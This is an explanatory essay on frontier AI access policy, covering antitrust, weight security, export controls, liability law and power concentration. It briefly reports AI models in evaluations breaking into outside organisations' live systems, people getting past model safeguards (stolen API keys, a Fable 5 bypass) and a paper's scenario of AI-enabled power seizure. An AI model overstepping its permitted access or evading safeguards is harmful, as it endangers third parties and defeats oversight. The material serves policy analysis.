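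But if the plaintiffs could prove that the companies agreed to slow down, good intentions might not be a defense. In 1978 an engineers' society told the Supreme Court that it had banned its members from competing on price because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument because competitors cannot defend an agreement not to compete by saying that competition is harmful. The companies would probably reply that they were preventing a danger that no customer was paying them to cause, but they would still be asking a court to weigh safety against competition.

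Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California threw out ChatGPT users' antitrust claim over Microsoft's former position as OpenAI's only cloud supplier. That claim was about a contract between a supplier and a customer, so the ruling is only a rough guide to how a court would treat an alleged agreement among competitors. No ruling on the *Buist* claims appears to be public yet.

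### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

Amodei asked for only a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A broad exemption might also protect a joint refusal to supply smaller developers, which would remain illegal if the exemption covered only sharing test results.

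In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to make it easier for AI developers to cooperate on safety, according to Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that earlier in the year senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill, which was then still under negotiation. In September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said that passing anything on AI soon would be challenging.

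The administration has been unreceptive. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. But Attorney General Todd Blanche said he did not want to prejudge the matter. Law360 summarized the administration's view in its headline as "moat-digging".

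Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller developer, is among the proposal's strongest opponents. He called it "a cartel by another name" and argued that the largest companies wanted to set the rules for everyone else. Cohere and the leaders both have an obvious interest in the outcome. If the leaders agreed on safety standards that only a very rich company could meet, and refused to supply anyone who fell short, a smaller developer could lose access to all of them at once.

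*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the request a ruse, but still proposes a structure for safety talks. OpenAI itself says it does not expect to need a waiver. Lehane compared the companies' work to the airline industry, where competitors may share sensitive information about safety. US agencies have also said that companies can exchange information to defend against cyberattacks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, similarly argues that existing law leaves more room for coordination than the debate suggests.

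These precedents support sharing facts about dangers much more strongly than they support a joint slowdown. For example, an airline can tell its competitors about a faulty part without agreeing with them to fly less.

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports an informal survey of antitrust experts on how the law should treat competitors that agree to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption for AI from Congress but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition.

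## Security risks, government limits and responsibility for safety

Competition law usually treats wider access as a benefit. The main argument against it is security, because every company that gets access to a model creates another opportunity for thieves to steal it or careless employees to leak it. Governments limit access partly for this reason, and new laws have begun to establish who is responsible for a model after it is transferred.

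### How access leaks

Anyone who obtains a customer's API key, the string of characters that identifies the customer to the server, can use the model as if they were that customer. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had collected keys Microsoft's customers left exposed online and resold access to OpenAI's models on Azure, with software that got around the safeguards. Some buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities. The model's owner can cancel a stolen key as soon as it notices the theft, but it cannot undo what people have already done with the model.

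The best-known leak of a restricted model involved a contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that a handful of people in a private chat group, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor, gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They guessed the model's online location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that helps to train AI models. The group was still using the model when the report appeared about two weeks later, though apparently not for attacks. An Anthropic spokesperson said the breach had stayed within the contractor's systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*.

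A partner can also fail to contain a model it is using legitimately. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into outside organisations' live systems. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, all six took place in the test environment of Irregular, a company that evaluates models for Anthropic, and affected three organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that much of the near-term danger comes from poor containment like this, rather than from the models' capability alone. If so, a smaller developer needs good containment even if it never holds a model's weights.

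Leaked weights are a worse problem, because nobody can revoke a copy. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed copy of a Mistral model. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and said the model was an old one. Neither leak is known to have done much harm, but both show how easily one person at an approved organisation can make restricted weights public.

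Employees who leave an AI developer take their knowledge of its research methods with them. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the computers on which Google trains its models. Ding had copied the files to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese companies. Most engineers who change employers steal nothing, but they still remember which experiments worked. California, where most of the leading AI developers are based, does not enforce most contracts that forbid people from joining a competitor.

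Charnock and colleagues warn that an outside evaluator who works for several AI developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The same could happen with a consultant or a licensee's engineers. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which file, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not take them away. These precautions protect documents much better than they prevent people from passing on what they remember.

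### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose each holder of a model has a chance *p* of leaking it in a given year, and that one holder's leak makes another's neither more nor less likely. The chance that at least one of *n* holders leaks it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At an invented 2% a year, five holders give 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%.

| Holders | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
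| 1 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 63.6% |
| 200 | 98.2% |

Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations and grew to about 200. Its members could only send requests to the model, so a leak would have let an intruder use it until Anthropic noticed, but not copy it. David Lindner, the head of security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the member organisations probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". Lindner also thought China must already have gained access, but the only evidence he offered was how easy the first breach had been.

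The formula assumes that leaks are independent, which is doubtful. AI companies rent from the same clouds, run much of the same software and hire the same contractors, so one flaw can expose several of them together. With *p* fixed at 2%, the chance of a leak ranges from 2%, if the five holders always leak together, to 10%, if no two ever leak in the same year. The 9.6% calculated by assuming independence is near the top of that range.

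A bigger problem is that *p* differs between holders. A thief who wants a particular model can try all of them and concentrate on the weakest. If four holders each have a 2% risk and the fifth has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98⁴, or about 17%. That is nearly double the risk if all five were at 2%, so a leader should probably worry more about who its partners are than about whether it has four or five.

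### What it takes to guard weights

In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, each designed to stop a stronger class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough budget of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A skilled professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang, or a dishonest employee | $1 million |
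| 4 | A leading state's hackers on an ordinary operation | $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's hackers on a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

RAND recommends that holders of model weights keep few copies, store them on closely monitored systems, and give very few people access. It also recommends checks on insiders, regular break-in tests by outsiders, and chips that keep the weights encrypted while the model runs. At the time, RAND considered the fifth level out of reach and thought developers would need government help to achieve it.

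Limiting how fast data can leave a system also helps protect model weights, because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy it in about 13 minutes. At a limit of one megabyte a second, which still allows plenty of text through, the same theft would take more than 11 days, giving the holder a much better chance of noticing it.

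When a leader licenses its weights, it has to rely on its partner to secure them too. The leader's own level 4 security does little to protect the weights if one of the licensee's data centres is at level 2. The leader can reduce this risk by supplying a sealed copy on encrypted chips, which the partner can run but its staff cannot read. However, this also prevents the partner from studying or retraining the model, which may be why it wanted the weights.

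The danger from a stolen copy declines as open-weight models catch up. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore exempts a model from its security commitments once anyone can download a more capable one. But open models may take longer to catch up on dangerous skills than on general tests. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model, on 41 real flaws in a widely used piece of browser software. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best closed models averaged about 20. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, as a thief with the weights could also do.

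### The June 2026 order

A government can cut off a customer's access even if the customer keeps its account secure. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent it a letter barring any foreign national from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

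The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also trains competing models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had turned up only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. A White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours", while nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift it, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

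Anthropic's later tests support its side of the technical dispute. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, though it adds that a US government testing centre judged its safeguards very strong. The results also do not show that the government was wrong to be cautious on 12 June, when neither side had fully examined the evidence.

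On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its new models and faster warnings about ways around their safeguards. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Commerce lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

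Whether the order was lawful is unclear. US export rules cover the release of controlled technology to a foreigner, even within the United States. Weights probably count as technology, but an API customer never receives them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects the government to argue that access amounts to a release because a customer could use the model's outputs to train a copy, but finds this argument weak. The same rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as this kind of release, although an expert can sometimes work out the source code from it. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet the order applied to all foreigners. A lawsuit was filed on 23 June, but the government lifted the order a week later.

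The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should write proper standards if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off.

Whoever was right about the law, smaller developers could lose access to a hosted model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a government can now withdraw one without notice, and that the customer usually has no claim against its supplier. They compare this with satellite navigation, where the United States could deny other countries its GPS signal, and Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Few developers could afford the equivalent in AI, but they could keep a tested open-weight model ready or buy from suppliers in more than one country.

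### US limits on Chinese-owned buyers

A developer's ownership can affect its access to frontier models as much as its location does. Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers, for example, extends to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned by companies based in China. A startup in Singapore could lose access to Claude if a Chinese company bought it, even if its staff, product and customers stayed the same.

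A US government rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies a similar test to computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding chip export limits by renting chips in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

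The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. One Nvidia H100 has a rating of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Microsoft used about 15,000 H100s to train MAI-1-preview, which was not a frontier model. Without a licence, a Chinese-owned developer could therefore still rent enough chips to fine-tune a model or train a small one, but not enough to compete at the frontier.

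The same rule formally removed the only US export control written for model weights. The Biden administration introduced the control in January 2025 for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the Trump administration dropped it that May, before its main requirements took effect. A leading developer that licensed its weights to a foreign company would still have to check the general export rules, and the Commerce Department could stop the deal with a letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

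Buying an American developer outright is harder still for a Chinese company. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks, and since 2018 it has also been able to review some minority stakes in companies with critical technology. A separate rule, in force since January 2025, restricts American investment in some Chinese AI companies.

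### China and the sale of Manus

China has begun to use similar powers. Manus was an AI agent company with Chinese founders that had moved its headquarters to Singapore and shut down its operations in China. When its agent launched in 2025, it ran partly on Claude, another developer's frontier model. In December 2025, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for more than $2 billion. On 27 April 2026, the Chinese government prohibited the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it (Cheng, 2026, *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus project*).

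The official announcement gave no detailed reasons. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), a Beijing lawyer's analysis, suggests that officials were worried about losing technology, data and skilled staff to an American competitor, and saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to escape review. Under China's rules, a foreign investor can gain "control" without a majority of the shares if it can materially influence a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. Read literally, this definition could cover many partnerships as well as purchases. A full review can take 105 working days, or longer if officials extend it.

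Meta and Manus took months to separate. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told employees to stop using Manus's product, while the founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) then reported that early investors, including Tencent, planned to pay $2 billion for it. By September, Manus was again operating independently under its founders (TechNode, 2026, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*). Meta probably kept only what its engineers had learned before the split.

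China also plans to control exports of the technology itself. In October 2026 it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Other technologies on the list would need a licence.

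The proposal covers running a model that contains restricted technology on servers abroad, but not using one through an API, website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The most common kinds of access would therefore be unaffected. In this respect the draft is milder than the US order of June, which stopped people from using an API. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports.

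AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. This matters to smaller developers everywhere because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Beijing can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, but it could block the release of the next generation abroad. Developers outside China would then have to rely on less capable American open-weight models.

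### Who answers for a transferred model

When a model or its capabilities pass to another company, the law could hold the original developer, the company that changed the model, or the company that sells it responsible. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act mostly place the duties on whoever trained the model. All three identify the most capable models by how much computation was used to train them.

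California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply to developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework, describe each new frontier model when they release it, and report serious incidents to the state. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. A startup that trains a frontier model therefore has these duties if its group's revenue exceeds the threshold, even if its own revenue is small. A licence doesn't make two companies affiliates, so Apple's agreement with Google does not combine their revenue.

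Under SB 53, giving another company a model's weights for commercial use counts as a release, so a leading developer must publish its report on how it manages the model's risks even if it has only one licensee. The licensee runs its own copy of the model but appears to have no such duty unless its own training uses more than 10²⁶ calculations.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version explicitly covered any model distilled from a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The amended Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely uses California's definitions and appears to omit the distillation clause.

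The EU's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third as much computing as the original training.

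| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁵ for the strictest duties |
| Affiliates | Their revenue counts towards $500 million | Apparently the same | No revenue test |
| Model changed by another company | Covered if that company's own training passes the threshold | Apparently the same | Covered if the change takes over a third of the original computing |
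| Distilled model | No separate rule | No separate rule, apparently | No separate rule, but making the training data counts, and the Commission can add models |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In a hypothetical case, a leading developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ calculations and licenses the weights. The licensee removes the safeguards and retrains the model with 10²⁵ calculations. The retraining uses a fiftieth of the original computing, far below the EU's one-third threshold, and a tenth of California's threshold. None of the three laws would automatically treat the licensee as the developer of a frontier model, even though it has changed how the model behaves.

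Suppose that another company distils the leader's model with 5 × 10²⁴ calculations, including those needed to produce the teacher's answers. That is half the number that would trigger the EU's strictest duties and a twentieth of the number that would trigger California's, although the student may do some tasks nearly as well as its teacher. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour, the training costs about $7 million. New York's original clause would have covered the student. The European Commission could still add the student to the strict category because of its capabilities or number of users, but only after someone noticed it.

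A clause about distillation would be hard to enforce because a developer that copied a model without permission is unlikely to admit it. It would work better for licensed distillation, where a contract records which model was copied. Judging models by what they can do might be the simplest improvement, although capability tests are slower and easier to dispute than a count of the calculations used in training.

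The laws also differ on stolen weights. In California, a theft counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. The EU's code of practice asks developers to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt. The EU's rule seems better, because a warning is most useful before anyone misuses the stolen weights.

Below these thresholds, ordinary law still applies. An injured person can sue the company that sold a product, and that company can try to recover any damages it pays from its supplier if their contract allows it. A smaller developer that distils or retrains a leader's model should expect to be held responsible for the resulting model, especially if it removed the leader's safeguards.

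### The concern about concentrated power

The case for withholding access assumes that leading developers can be trusted with the technology. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued for wide access in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He warned that if AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, restricting it to a few companies and governments would give them power over everyone else, and that they might abuse it or lose it to people who would. He argued that wide access would let far more people study the dangers and build defences.

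In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a more specific danger. People who seize power have always needed the help of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. A small group with sole access to very capable AI might not need them, because it could use the AI to plan, hack and eventually fight. The paper recommended that developers share capabilities widely where this is safe, and with several independent institutions where it is not. By this reasoning, the models that a leading developer keeps internal are the most worrying, because outsiders cannot use them to catch up or find out what they can do.

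Elizabeth Seger and colleagues replied to arguments like Howard's in a 2023 paper on open-sourcing highly capable models. They accepted that wider access has benefits, but argued that for some models the risk of misuse may be too great. They also argued that society can get many of the benefits in other ways, such as giving researchers controlled access and giving the public more say in how developers behave. Criminals and hostile states can also get hold of a leaked model as easily as honest competitors can.

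Both arguments seem right about the danger they describe, and the choice between them depends partly on the kind of access. If a leading developer gives five companies its model weights, there are five more places to steal them from. API access adds much less risk because it creates no new copies, but it also does less to spread power, since the leader or its government can still cut off all five companies.

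Who gets access also matters. Most deals that provide weights or unreleased models have gone to companies such as Apple and Microsoft, which are already among the richest in the world. These deals give a leading developer a stronger competitor, which has some value, but they do little for startups, universities or most countries. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Spreading access among American companies would not ease concerns about that concentration.

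Strict security requirements can themselves concentrate power. Few companies could afford to defend model weights against a leading state, so requiring this of every holder would exclude nearly all smaller developers. The requirement might be justified for a model that could help people build biological weapons, but for a model only slightly better than one anyone can download, it would mostly protect leading developers from competition.
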